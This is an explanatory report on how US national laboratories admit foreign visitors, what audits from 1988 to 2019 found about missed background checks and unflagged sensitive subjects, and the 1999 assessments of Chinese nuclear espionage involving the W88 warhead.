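# Foreign visitors at US national laboratories: the espionage record and what it means for hosting delegations at AI developers

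## How the laboratories admit foreign visitors

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, most of which are run by contractors. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Every year the laboratories admit thousands of foreign scientists, some for an afternoon of talks and some for years of joint research. Since 1988 auditors, congressional committees, intelligence agencies and panels of scientists have disagreed about how much espionage the practice leads to. This record is also relevant to newer hosts of foreign delegations, such as companies that build advanced AI systems and government institutes that test them, because they also have secrets to guard.

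### What the laboratories do, and why foreigners come

Ten of the 17 national laboratories belong to DOE's Office of Science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. They study subjects ranging from the genome to the Earth's climate and run "user facilities", scientific installations open to outside researchers. The weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore) also do a good deal of open science. *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, lists biomedicine, microelectronics and climate research among their subjects, alongside weapons design.

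DOE's policy in the 1990s, according to GAO, was to use foreign visits to gain from other countries' scientific advances and to keep down the cost of research. Some visits also served American security directly. In 1994 five Russians spent three days at Los Alamos on the control and physical protection of nuclear materials, and in 1995 another 13 came for a one-day workshop on stabilizing, storing and disposing of plutonium. That same year 30 French nationals began one- to two-year assignments at Livermore on inertial confinement fusion, which has uses in both energy research and weapons testing. A rule barring foreigners from sensitive subjects would have excluded all of these visitors.

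Foreign visits grew quickly after the Cold War. GAO counted 5,983 to the three weapons laboratories in 1994, 6,212 in 1995 and 6,998 in 1996. Los Alamos and Livermore each received about 2,800 of the 1996 total, and Sandia about half as many. DOE estimated that all its laboratories together received 20,000 or more that year. GAO's earlier statement, *DOE Security* (1996), put the annual average since 1993 at 55 percent above the level of 1986 and 1987.

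Almost 30 percent of the visitors to the weapons laboratories came from sensitive countries, which DOE lists over concerns about security, nuclear proliferation, regional instability or terrorism. In 1997 the list had 25 names, including Israel, India and Taiwan, but Russia, China and India accounted for more than four-fifths of the visits from sensitive countries between 1994 and 1996. DOE removed 13 countries from the list in 1994, including South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, so counts of "sensitive" visitors from different years may not cover the same nationalities.

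### What there is to protect, and where it sits

Information at a laboratory falls into three broad classes. Staff publish the open science, and only people with a security clearance may see classified information. The third class, between these two, is sensitive unclassified information, which the government now calls controlled unclassified information. UCOR, a cleanup contractor at DOE's Oak Ridge site, defines it as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects but that is not classified under the Atomic Energy Act or the executive order on secrecy. It includes export-controlled designs, companies' proprietary data and certain facts about nuclear facilities.

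Foreigners can sometimes see classified material, but under separate arrangements. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) ties such visits to international agreements or treaties, and in the 1990s the visitors were mainly nationals of Britain and other NATO countries. The visitor program that auditors and committees have debated covers unclassified work.

The buildings follow a similar grading:

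- Open areas, such as cafeterias and museums, admit the general public. DOE's current name for them is general access areas.
- Controlled areas, or property protection areas, hold valuable equipment and sensitive unclassified information, but no classified work goes on there. Visitors need a badge, and receptionists or card readers control the doors.
- Security areas hold classified work, behind guards and gates. In the 1990s a foreigner could enter one only under a specific security plan and with an escort at all times.

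Laboratory records showed that only about 5 to 10 percent of foreign visitors entered security areas, usually briefly. According to officials, most of the others worked in controlled areas. The typical visitor was therefore in a building without classified papers, but some of the employees he or she met there knew classified work in detail.

### One application from start to finish

The order now in force is the Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, dated 31 March 2026. A DOE order binds a contractor through its contract, so each laboratory has to add the new text to its contract. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, did so on 2 April.

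When a chemist at a laboratory wants a foreign colleague to join a project for a year, the first thing to check is the colleague's citizenship. A 2024 law bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the weapons laboratories and some other nuclear sites, except for public areas or with a case-by-case waiver. If that law does not apply, the host files a request in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, DOE's national database of such requests. The request lists the information or technology the visitor will use, the areas they will enter, the dates and reason for the stay, and the DOE program the stay advances.

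The host must be an employee of DOE or its contractor, understand the work well enough to follow what the visitor is doing, and report suspicious activity. Each site must also keep the number of visitors per host reasonable, though the order sets no figure. Foreign employees may act as hosts, but a national of a state sponsor of terrorism may not host any other foreigner, and a national of a "country of risk", a narrower category than the sensitive list, may not host people from any listed country.

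Most foreign researchers submit a curriculum vitae and sign a statement that it is true, under threat of prosecution. Applicants with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism answer a much longer questionnaire. They list ten years of employment without gaps, every published paper with its coauthors, and any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years. They also report any military or intelligence service and any close relatives who work for such a government. The review considers birthplace and employer as well as citizenship, so a Canadian citizen born in Moscow is reviewed as a Russian national.

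Reviewers consider the subject of a visit as well as the visitor's country. Under the Department of Energy (DOE) order, a topic is sensitive if export-control rules cover it, if it involves certain categories of controlled information, such as the vulnerabilities of computer systems, or if DOE has marked it as restricted in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies that DOE wants to protect and that no other control covers. When a country-of-risk national asks to work in a restricted field, the local DOE office must first agree to pursue the case. The sponsors then explain in writing how the visit benefits the United States, DOE's intelligence office carries out a deeper vetting, and an under secretary or a designee decides. Research at a user facility outside the weapons complex is exempt from this extra review if the visitor comes under a standard user agreement.

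The next step is a background check, which DOE calls an indices check. DOE asks other US agencies, including the FBI and CIA, whether they have anything on file about the visitor. A national of a sensitive country normally cannot begin a visit to a national laboratory until the result arrives, and DOE advises hosts to apply at least 45 days ahead. Results are valid for two years. In exceptional circumstances, a counterintelligence officer's opinion can replace the check, but never for someone the laboratory is hiring. A clean result means only that the agencies found nothing in their files. DOE officials told GAO in 1997 that they rarely refused visitors because of adverse information. Instead, they escorted them more closely, shortened their stays, or limited the buildings and subjects open to them.

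A US citizen must give the final approval. In most cases this is the head of the local DOE office, who may delegate the power to the laboratory's director. Counterintelligence officers advise but have no veto. A director who disagrees with their assessment must refer the case back to the local DOE office, and an unresolved dispute can go up to an under secretary.

Each laboratory decides in its own security plan who needs an escort. In the 1990s, Livermore gave short-term foreign visitors white badges and long-term ones red badges, while Sandia's gray badges did not show that the wearer was a foreigner. In controlled areas at Los Alamos and Sandia at the time, a host had to know where the visitor was and what he or she was doing, but did not have to be in the room.

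Sites must decide on computer access separately from physical access. A Department of Energy (DOE) notice from between 1999 and 2004 required sites to name the systems a foreigner could use and for how long, assess the risk in writing, and audit the access afterwards. It also restricted logins from outside DOE premises by non-resident nationals of sensitive countries. The 2026 order goes further in one respect by requiring a separate access request for remote use of DOE information or technology, even if the person never visits a site.

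Counterintelligence officers brief hosts on matters such as which subjects to avoid, and debrief them to look for signs that a foreign intelligence service is interested in the laboratory or its staff. In the 1990s the officers did this for a sample of visits, which they chose by country and topic. Within 15 days of the visitor's last day, the site must record in the database how the stay ended.

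Several kinds of contact fall outside this sequence. Public events and requests for information that is already public and not sensitive need no access request. When senior officials meet representatives of foreign governments at DOE headquarters, the officials may suspend the advance reviews, so a ministerial delegation can face less prior scrutiny than a visiting postdoctoral researcher. To use this exception, the officials must follow a security plan, keep the visit to one day or less, and have staff log it within one working day.

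### How the rules have changed since 1992

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Visits and Assignments by Foreign Nationals* (Order 1240.2b, 1992), which was in force during GAO's 1997 audit, divided stays into visits of up to 30 days and assignments of more than 30 days and up to two years with extensions. An assignee could be a guest, a consultant or a foreign employee of the laboratory. More than a quarter of foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories in the mid-1990s were assignees. The 2026 order drops the distinction and refers only to access requests. These can run for two years if the person comes from a listed country, enters a security area or works on a sensitive subject, and for four years otherwise.

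Under the 1992 order, every assignment from a sensitive country required a background check beforehand. For short visits, the laboratories only had to submit the names, and the Department of Energy's counterintelligence staff chose whom to check. Congress passed a stricter law in October 1999. According to the department's *DOE O 142.3A* (2010), the law bars citizens and agents of sensitive countries from entering a national laboratory's facilities until a background review is complete, except in public areas of the weapons laboratories. The 2026 order still normally requires the check in advance for both short and long stays.

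The definition of a sensitive subject has also changed. The 1992 order listed specific topics, such as plutonium handling and the detection of nuclear explosions, and added three tests: whether a technology fell under export control, had both civil and military uses, or was advancing so fast that the government might soon restrict it. Those tests left hosts a lot of room for judgment. The present definition refers to regulations, a government registry and the risk matrix, so a host can look a topic up, but the definition can only be as current as those documents.

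### Five ways a visit can cost secrets

"Espionage by visitors" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Five routes cover the ground.

1. *Taking or observing.* The visitor copies, removes or simply sees material that the visit was never meant to include. Boxes marked as sensitive, which auditors learned had stood in a hallway open to foreign visitors, offered exactly this chance.
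2. *Elicitation.* The visitor draws protected information out of an employee through ordinary-seeming conversation. The employee may never notice, and may hold the information only in memory.
3. *Spotting for recruitment.* The visitor finds out which employees know valuable things and might be open to an approach. A foreign intelligence service makes the approach later, perhaps in another country.
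4. *Cover for an existing agent.* An employee who already works for a foreign service needs an innocent reason to meet its people, and a scientific visit supplies one.
5. *A network foothold.* The visitor uses an account, or a machine that someone has left unlocked, to get into the laboratory's computers, and may keep that access after going home.

Counterintelligence specialists told GAO that even a short stay lets a foreigner identify and target information, and that long or repeated contact builds relationships a foreign government can exploit. GAO gave no example of a visit used as cover for an existing agent. Its unclassified report could not have shown whether this had happened, because details of the espionage incidents of the 1980s and 1990s were still classified.

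The admission procedure protects against some of these routes better than others. Escorts and locked doors make it harder to take papers or reach an unattended computer, but they do little about a conversation over lunch, where the main defense is briefing the hosts. With recruitment and cover, an employee gives away the secret, perhaps years after the visitor's badge has expired, so the relevant safeguard is for staff to report their foreign contacts to counterintelligence officers. In an undated policy statement, the Department of Energy's Office of Counterintelligence required employees to report certain relationships with citizens of sensitive countries and conceded that earlier guidance had left people confused about which ones to report.

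The routes also differ in the evidence they leave. An inspection can find a missing document or an odd login, but a productive conversation leaves no trace. A recruitment that began with a visit may, when discovered, look like only a case of a disloyal employee.

### Main events, 1988 to 2026

- October 1988: GAO reported major weaknesses in the control of foreign visitors at the weapons laboratories.
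- September 1992: DOE issued Order 1240.2b in its amended form.
- August 1994: Los Alamos and Sandia began to use an exception that spared most of their sensitive-country visitors a background check.
- September 1997: GAO published its second full audit of the three laboratories.
- February 1998: President Clinton ordered a separate DOE counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024); DOE's 2026 order dates the directive to February 1999.
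- May 1999: a House select committee released the Cox Report, on China's acquisition of US military technology.
- June 1999: the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board published *Science at its Best, Security at its Worst*.
- July 1999: Energy Secretary Bill Richardson (1999), in *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments*, rescinded the 1992 order and extended stricter rules to more sites.
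- October 1999: Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that runs the weapons program, and made advance background reviews a legal duty.
- December 2002: DOE's inspector general, the department's internal auditor, reported on the visitor program.
- June 2004: DOE replaced the 1999 directives with the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2004), Order 142.3.
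- March 2008: the inspector general reported again.
- March 2010: Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman (2010), in *Unclassified Foreign National Visits and Assignments*, dropped advance checks for many sensitive-country visitors to open and controlled areas, with some sites excepted.
- October 2010: DOE issued Order 142.3A.
- December 2019: a third audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019), found that earlier problems persisted.
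- January 2021: DOE issued Order 142.3B.
- December 2024: Congress barred Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian citizens from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories, unless they obtain a waiver.
- March 2026: DOE issued Order 142.3C, which carries out that ban.

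## What auditors found in the visitor program

GAO audited the visitor program at the three weapons laboratories in 1988 and 1997, and DOE's inspector general has audited it at the science laboratories as well. Both used much the same method. They selected a set of visits, looked up what the DOE order in force required for each, and counted how often the laboratory had complied. This method is good at finding background checks that were never requested, but poor at detecting stolen secrets.

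### The first count, 1986 and 1987

Senator John Glenn, chairman of the Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked for the first audit in July 1987. The resulting report, GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988), covers January 1986 through September 1987, when 6,662 foreigners visited the three laboratories. The auditors read the files of 1,118 of them. They selected every visitor from a communist country or another that DOE considered sensitive at Livermore and Sandia, a random 78 percent of such visitors at Los Alamos, and 100 visitors from other countries at each laboratory. The sample included 818 of the 897 visitors from sensitive countries, so its counts for that group need little extrapolation.

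DOE's rules required background checks on 176 of the 181 visitors from communist countries in the sample. DOE received six of the results before the visitor arrived and 51 during or after the visit. It never obtained the other 119. The rules required checks on only 77 of the 637 visitors from other sensitive countries, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, and DOE had the results in time for 14 of them.

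The two DOE field offices failed in different ways. Albuquerque, which oversaw Los Alamos and Sandia, had not requested 138 of the 143 checks missing there. San Francisco, which oversaw Livermore, had requested nearly all of its missing checks, but the intelligence agencies sometimes took more than six months to answer. In August 1986 San Francisco ordered that no visitor from a communist country enter Livermore until the results of their check came back. Of the next 30 such visitors, two had results when they entered. The office waived the rule for 15, and the other 13 entered with neither results nor a waiver.

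GAO asked the FBI to search its files for 151 visitors for whom DOE had no background check. The CIA refused a similar request and would not show GAO the information it had already sent to DOE. Even so, the auditors found three suspected foreign agents among the visitors. One had spent several days at a laboratory six weeks before DOE received the file linking the visitor to a foreign intelligence service. Another entered a secure area under escort, although the field office manager had told headquarters that he would keep the visitor to public areas. In a separate case, DOE refused a visitor whom a federal official had linked to gathering nuclear weapons information. The visitor instead met laboratory staff off site and, with the host's help, watched his program run on a supercomputer at another federal facility.

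The laboratories also missed most visits that involved sensitive subjects. They had flagged one of the 818 visits. GAO found at least 37 more that involved topics on DOE's list of sensitive subjects, such as inertial confinement fusion and the use of lasers to enrich uranium, and another 14 on weapons-related topics that the list omitted, such as high explosives. Sixty-five visitors came from institutions on the Nuclear Proliferation Watch List, a classified DOE list of foreign facilities suspected of weapons work. DOE had compiled the list to show the Commerce Department which exports to refer for review, but the field offices that approved visits did not know it existed.

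DOE officials told GAO that none of this had caused significant security problems. They pointed out that a background check returns only what the agencies already know. They assumed that every visitor was a potential risk, and relied mainly on security plans written before a visit and reports that hosts wrote after it. That would have been a reasonable defense if DOE had received the plans and reports, but it had received only 89 of the 248 plans its order required, partly because Sandia wrote most of its plans and then did not send them in. Hosts had filed 44 of 187 required reports on time and never filed 55. Some of DOE's own security officials disagreed with their colleagues. They told GAO that DOE had found few problems because the checks were so lax, and had taken false comfort from that.

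Missing records also kept laboratories from learning about each other's concerns with visitors. About 13 percent of the visitors from countries of concern did not appear in the headquarters database. One laboratory declined to extend an Austrian researcher's stay after a check raised concerns about him. He later visited a different laboratory several times, and that laboratory was unaware of the concerns.

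### 1994 to 1996: 892 checks on 5,472 visits

In May 1996 the House Committee on National Security ordered another audit. This time GAO worked from DOE and laboratory databases covering January 1994 to December 1996, whose accuracy it did not independently verify. Its main result concerned visits by people from sensitive countries:

| Laboratory | Share of visits checked | Background checks | Visits from sensitive countries |
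|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

All three laboratories worked under the same DOE order, but DOE had granted Los Alamos and Sandia a partial exemption, which they began to use in August 1994. It required them to request a background check only if a visitor would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Officials explained the exemption by citing the backlogs and paperwork costs caused by the volume of visitors, and said some visits did not take place because the checks did not come back in time. Livermore never asked for an exemption.

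The exemption made the low rate of checks legal but probably did not cause it, because the same two laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, were already skipping most checks when the rules still required them. In the 1988 sample, DOE eventually obtained checks on 43 of Livermore's 60 visitors from communist countries, 14 of the 94 at Los Alamos who needed one, and none of the 22 at Sandia.

The checks were uneven across nationalities. Of the 139 at Los Alamos, 116 were on Russians. DOE obtained 12 checks for 746 visits by Chinese citizens there, and two for 244 Chinese visits to Sandia. FBI counterintelligence officials told GAO that checking so few Russians and Chinese was not an effective use of the process.

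GAO also documented 13 cases in which someone with suspected foreign intelligence connections entered without a check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. US counterintelligence agencies confirmed that "several" of these visitors had known or suspected ties. DOE had approved eight more such people for Sandia, but the records were too poor to show whether they ever visited. GAO could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed US security, but it objected that the laboratories had no chance to take precautions.

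The auditors again had only part of the evidence. The CIA withheld its data on visitors' backgrounds, including the CIA information in DOE's own files, because the data were sensitive. The FBI helped with some background checks but refused to give details of possible espionage at the laboratories, citing its policy on disclosure. GAO could therefore document thirteen such visitors, but there may have been more.

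### A worked example: what the missing checks might have turned up

About 4 percent of the checks that DOE did obtain returned adverse information, which comes to roughly 36 of the 892. Suppose the visits without a check were like the visits with one:

5,472 − 892 = 4,580 visits without a check

4,580 × 0.04 ≈ 183 visits with adverse information on file

"About 4 percent" is rounded and could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5 percent, or 160 to 206 visits. The assumption that the two groups were alike adds more uncertainty than the rounding.

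The figure of 183 is probably too high. DOE checked people who were staying longer, entering security areas or discussing sensitive subjects. If they were more likely to have a file, the rate among unchecked visitors would be lower. The data also count visits rather than people. A Russian physicist who came five times would appear five times among the 4,580, so the number of people must be smaller. And headquarters already had a recent result for some of the "unchecked" visitors, so DOE did not ask again.

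Other considerations push the figure up. A few of the 892 checks were for visits that never took place, so slightly more than 4,580 real visits went unchecked. A foreign service that knew which laboratories rarely had visitors checked would have had reason to send its people there. The agencies' files are also incomplete, and an undetected spy would have no adverse record to find. The mix of nationalities differed too, with Russians accounting for about half the checks but only 39 percent of the unchecked visits, though it is hard to know whether this raises or lowers the figure.

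The calculation estimates how many visits would have produced a warning if the visitor had been checked. The number is probably in the low hundreds over three years, or fewer if the people DOE chose to check were much riskier than the rest. Even if it were exact, it would not be a count of spies. An adverse result means that an agency's files hold something of concern, such as a suspected tie to an intelligence service or a terrorist group. The suspicion may be wrong, and even if it is right, the visitor may have done nothing at the laboratory but physics.

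### Were the checks worth having?

DOE accepted all of GAO's recommendations in 1997 but objected that the audit overstated the value of background checks. It argued that foreign intelligence services increasingly relied on "non-official collectors" instead of intelligence officers, and that these collectors would have clean records. GAO replied that it regarded a check as one factor among several and was only asking DOE to follow its own order.

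DOE's objection is valid but limited. If the people who collect information are mostly working scientists with no intelligence history, a clean result is very weak evidence that a visitor isn't one of them. But a check can help identify visitors who do have a record, and counterintelligence officers at DOE and the laboratories told GAO that they wanted routine checks on visitors from sensitive countries.

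How much a check helps depends on what the laboratory does with the result. DOE rarely refused anyone over an adverse result and took extra precautions instead, but GAO did not report how many of the roughly 36 adverse results led to precautions. Without that number, nobody can say what the 4,580 missing checks would have achieved. At best, the checks were a cheap source of warnings, and only about people whom some US agency already suspected.

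### Unflagged subjects

Between January 1994 and July 1996, the laboratories flagged 72 visits as involving sensitive subjects, far more than the single case in the earlier sample. GAO reviewed the records of 167 other visits and found "numerous" ones that appeared to involve them too. An Indian citizen from a defense-related facility visited Los Alamos to study the structure of beryllium compounds, and beryllium metal is used in nuclear weapons. Russians worked with Los Alamos on detecting secret nuclear tests, a topic the order explicitly named. Sixteen visits and assignments to Livermore concerned inertial confinement fusion, which Livermore had flagged as sensitive on other occasions.

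The auditors chose the 167 records by judgment, looking for likely problems, so their result cannot be used to estimate a rate for all visits. It is also uncertain how many of the cases were real failures. DOE's export-control officials said that, based on the visits' stated purposes, the laboratories should have sent them these requests, but that they could not fully determine from the paperwork whether a sensitive subject had come up.

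The missing flags stemmed from a disagreement about what "sensitive" meant. Laboratory managers generally treated anything unclassified and publishable as safe to discuss. They pointed out that scientists all over the world study inertial confinement fusion, and that Livermore publishes its unclassified work on it. DOE officials answered that sensitivity depends on who is asking. A fact the French already know may fill a gap in another country's program, and a host at Livermore is in no position to know where the gaps are. This is a strong reason to have someone other than the host read the request. In August 1996 Livermore gave that job to an official with weapons experience, who found that most visits were harmless but some needed attention. Sandia brought in an export-control reviewer that December.

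### Classified material in the mail

The 1997 audit comes closest to showing an actual loss where it describes mishandled information. According to laboratory records from 1991 to 1997, one department sent a newsletter containing classified information to 24 people without clearances, 11 of them foreign visitors, including some from a sensitive country. Employees also let classified information slip to foreigners at unclassified workshops and conferences. At one laboratory, someone left six boxes of papers marked "sensitive material" in red letters in a hallway that foreign visitors used.

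In the newsletter and workshop cases, employees gave classified information to foreigners by mistake. Background checks on the recipients would not have changed what they received. GAO did not establish whether any of the information reached a foreign government.

Other incidents involved staff who ignored the rules or went around them. One employee hosted people from sensitive countries on ten occasions without the required approvals. When another was told to restrict the hours of the foreign researchers assisting him, he moved them and the research to a site outside the laboratory. In a test, an employee did nothing after seeing a security team without badges carry a complete computer system out of a building open to foreign visitors while talking loudly about what to take next.

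DOE's own surveys in 1996 and 1997 missed these weaknesses and rated the visitor program at all three laboratories satisfactory, because they mainly examined how the program was organized and managed and did not test whether a visitor could get at sensitive papers. Only Sandia had studied that question. Its assessment, completed in March 1997, found no sign that visitors had compromised sensitive information. Sandia nevertheless began to confine those staying more than 30 days to zones where they could work with their own project team but not enter neighboring research areas.

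The labs had few counterintelligence staff who might have noticed a pattern. In 1996 Los Alamos had nearly 1,000 visitors from sensitive countries and spent $100,000 on counterintelligence, enough for about one officer. Livermore had about 550 such visitors and five times the staff. Congress added $5 million for counterintelligence across DOE in fiscal 1997, but some sites then cut their own spending. GAO also found that DOE had never assessed which of its technologies foreign intelligence services were after, so it had no firm basis for deciding where the new officers should focus. A year later, the auditors told Congress that the problems of 1988 essentially remained, in testimony summarized as GAO's *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist* (1998).

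### The inspector general's audits, 2002 to 2019

The next audit came after the 1999 law on advance background reviews had taken effect. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2002) tested the new arrangements at two national laboratories. It found that some visitors had still entered before their approvals and checks were complete, some lacked current passports or visas, and the laboratories were not putting enough information into the central tracking database.

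The follow-up, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2008), covered four laboratories and two headquarters offices. Auditors randomly sampled 188 sensitive-country nationals at three of the laboratories and compared their database entries with the underlying documents. They found that 104 entries were incomplete, wrong or out of date, ranging from 19 of 66 at one science laboratory to 53 of 58 at a weapons laboratory. Most of the errors concerned visas and immigration status. They meant that DOE might be unable to tell the police or the FBI who was on its sites, but not that a dangerous person had got in.

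Late closures mattered more for security because closing a visitor's record was the cue to end their access. The laboratories missed the 15-day deadline for closing records for 96 of 179 completed visits, and 24 of those records stayed open for more than a year. One researcher kept a working badge after the laboratory had revoked his assignment. He entered the site after hours twice the following month, when his background check had also expired. Staff learned of this only from the auditors and could not say where he had gone or why.

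The auditors also interviewed hosts. At one science laboratory, 4 of 9 had never seen the security plan for their own visitor or did not know what was in it. At another, 12 of 23 did not know the plan. Many said that an administrator in their division kept the plans and had never passed them on. All of these hosts had taken the required training, so more training would not obviously have helped. The inspector general blamed the sites for never checking whether hosts followed their training.

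The auditors also found a gap in computer security at one weapons laboratory, where some foreign visitors used their own laptops, unsupervised, in rooms with live connections to the internal network. Counterintelligence officers there worried that a visitor could plug in, copy large amounts of data and leave malicious code behind. The auditors reported no case of this.

The third audit, by the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General, is dated 30 December 2019 but has a 2020 report number. The office reported that the program involved about 55,000 foreign nationals over fiscal years 2014 to 2016, or roughly 18,000 a year, which is within the range of 15,000 to 20,000 that DOE had estimated at the time of GAO's first audit. DOE had added automatic checks of immigration documents against visit dates and had taken steps to make sites close finished visits and cut off access. The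 office still concluded that earlier problems remained unresolved, but it saw no sign of unauthorized access at the sites it visited, a better result than in 2008.

### Employees' foreign ties, and companies seeking grants

The two latest reports cover programs related to the visitor program. *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (DOE Office of Inspector General, August 2025) covers the laboratories' own employees. Order 486.1A bars them from talent recruitment programs sponsored by foreign governments and requires them to disclose certain other ties to countries of risk. Inspectors collected all 89 disclosures that 16 of the 17 laboratories had reported for fiscal 2021 and 2022, and found that 49 lacked at least one of the ten required pieces of information. Laboratories had failed to submit nine quarterly reports, and the oversight body responsible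 for reviewing the reports had never done so.

DOE's managers accepted the recommendations but called the report's warning about national security "overly broad", because the inspectors had looked only at reporting and administration. They had a point, because a blank field on a form is weak evidence of divided loyalty. Forms that are never submitted are the more serious weakness, and a review of submitted forms can hardly detect them. Investigators in the same office had found a laboratory employee who falsely denied foreign government ties from 2019 through 2021. The order set no penalty for false denials and did not require employees to certify each year that they had nothing to report.

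The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (January 2026) concerns applicants for DOE grants and loans. A new office, which grew from 3 staff in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, reviews these applicants for foreign ownership, control or influence. The auditors judged that the office had enough people and authority, but criticized it for working for two years without a final handbook and for having no written agreement with DOE's intelligence office on who does what. These findings do not bear directly on laboratory visitors, but they show DOE again running a vetting process before settling its procedures.

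### Forty years of the same faults

The percentages from these audits do not form a trend, because the auditors examined different laboratories under different rules and counted different things. The kinds of fault are easier to compare. In 1988, 1997 and 2002, auditors found people from sensitive countries inside the laboratories without a completed check. The 2002 finding came three years after Congress had made the check a legal requirement. The 2008 problem was narrower. Hosts at one weapons laboratory failed to mark visits as sensitive, so the visits did not trigger the reviews required before a foreigner could use sensitive data. GAO had found the same fault in 1988 and 1997, when hosts decided what counted as sensitive and nobody else reviewed their decisions. Auditors also found incomplete central records in 1988, 2002 and 2008.

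DOE fixed some of the problems. Its officials had shelved a shared visitor database in 1988 because of the cost, but one existed by 2002, although the sites filled it in badly. By 2008 DOE had corrected the passport and visa lapses for on-site visits, and by 2019 the database could catch a visa that would expire too soon. A clerk or a computer can carry out these fixes, while the problems that kept returning were in steps that relied on a busy scientist to read a security plan, recognize a sensitive topic or report that a colleague had gone home.

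GAO wrote in 1988 that it could not determine whether sensitive or classified information had been lost, and in 1998 it still told Congress only that the problems in the program "could lead to" losses. The strongest official claim that GAO cited came from a 1983 DOE study, which concluded that potential adversaries might already have obtained a significant amount of important technology through visits and assignments. The auditors could establish that a laboratory had skipped a check or left a badge active, but to establish that a visitor had taken something, they would have needed investigative files that the FBI declined to give them.

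## The 1999 intelligence assessments and the Cox Report

In the spring of 1999, a team of analysts from the US intelligence agencies and a select committee of the House of Representatives each published conclusions about China. Both groups had much better access to classified evidence than GAO's auditors, and both concluded that Chinese espionage had obtained classified information about American nuclear warheads. Neither could say publicly who had passed on the most important information, or how. They inferred the loss from Chinese weapons tests and a Chinese document.

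### Chinese tests and the W88

The case centered on the W88, a thermonuclear warhead that US submarines carry on the Trident D-5 missile. It is small and tapered enough to fit inside a slender reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. China's warheads of the late 1970s were far heavier, roughly like American designs of the 1950s, and only large missiles or aircraft could carry them.

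China conducted a series of nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996. In the second chapter of the Cox Report, the House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that the tests served to develop small, light warheads. It based this on data about explosive yields, China's testing habits and its missile program. Such warheads suit missiles carried by road vehicles or submarines, which are hard for an enemy to find and destroy.

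The tests started a debate inside the US government about whether China had developed the warheads alone. The committee argued that it could not have, because China's 45 tests between 1964 and 1996 were too few to develop advanced thermonuclear warheads without help. The United States had conducted about 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the American total covers every weapon the country ever developed, and a country that comes second knows from the start that a small warhead is possible. The committee did not estimate how many tests one small warhead requires.

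According to the committee, the tests raised suspicions and a document then confirmed them. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2006), a history of the affair, says that suspicions about the W88 also led analysts to reexamine the tests. The tests and the document are therefore not fully independent evidence, because analysts interpreted one in light of the other.

### The walk-in's document

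In 1995 a walk-in, or unannounced volunteer, brought a US government office in Asia what an intelligence official called "pounds and pounds" of Chinese papers on missiles, nuclear weapons and other military programs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says*, analysts soon found that nearly all of the material was old, already known or irrelevant. The exception was a 1988 report, classified "Secret" by Chinese officials, that contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other American warheads.

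After several meetings, the CIA concluded in 1996 that China's Ministry of State Security had controlled the man all along. Nobody could explain why a Chinese spy agency would reveal its own success, but the Congressional Research Service collected several theories. Chinese officials may have wanted to build up the man's credibility, make their nuclear deterrent look stronger, set off a disruptive spy hunt, or make Americans so suspicious of Chinese students that the students would go home. The officials may also have blundered. Other theories were that a rival of China may have planted the papers or that the man may have sold them for profit.

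These doubts weaken some conclusions much more than others. CIA analysts and other specialists who reviewed the report concluded that it contained real US design information. If the papers came from Chinese intelligence, China had that information, even if everything the man said about himself was false. Only the theory that the document was planted would undermine this conclusion. But the report is poor evidence of what else China had, because someone may have selected it for Americans to see. It also does not show who supplied the information or whether Chinese designers used any of it in the tests.

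### What the intelligence agencies would vouch for

In February 1999 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, appointed Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programs, to assess the damage. Walpole's team included analysts from the CIA, FBI, Defense Department and other agencies, and weapons designers from the three laboratories. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999) says the team was to separate what it knew, what it did not know and what it could not know, and to distinguish judgments based on evidence from speculation based on experience. A panel of outside experts led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, then reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

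The full assessment is classified. The fuller of two published versions of its main conclusions, the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, supports this summary:

| How sure the analysts were | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Stated as fact | China obtained classified US nuclear weapons information by espionage. It had at least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the one for the W88, and information on various design concepts, including those of the neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation. |
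| Probable | The information sped up China's work on future weapons. China more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. |
| Unknown | How much China obtained in all, whether it acquired any design documents or blueprints, and whether it passed information to other countries. |
| Impossible to determine | How much each of China's sources contributed. |

The analysts also reported that the collection effort had not yet led to any apparent modernization of China's deployed nuclear forces. They saw a benefit in design work, where the information let Chinese designers concentrate on promising approaches and avoid some unpromising ones.

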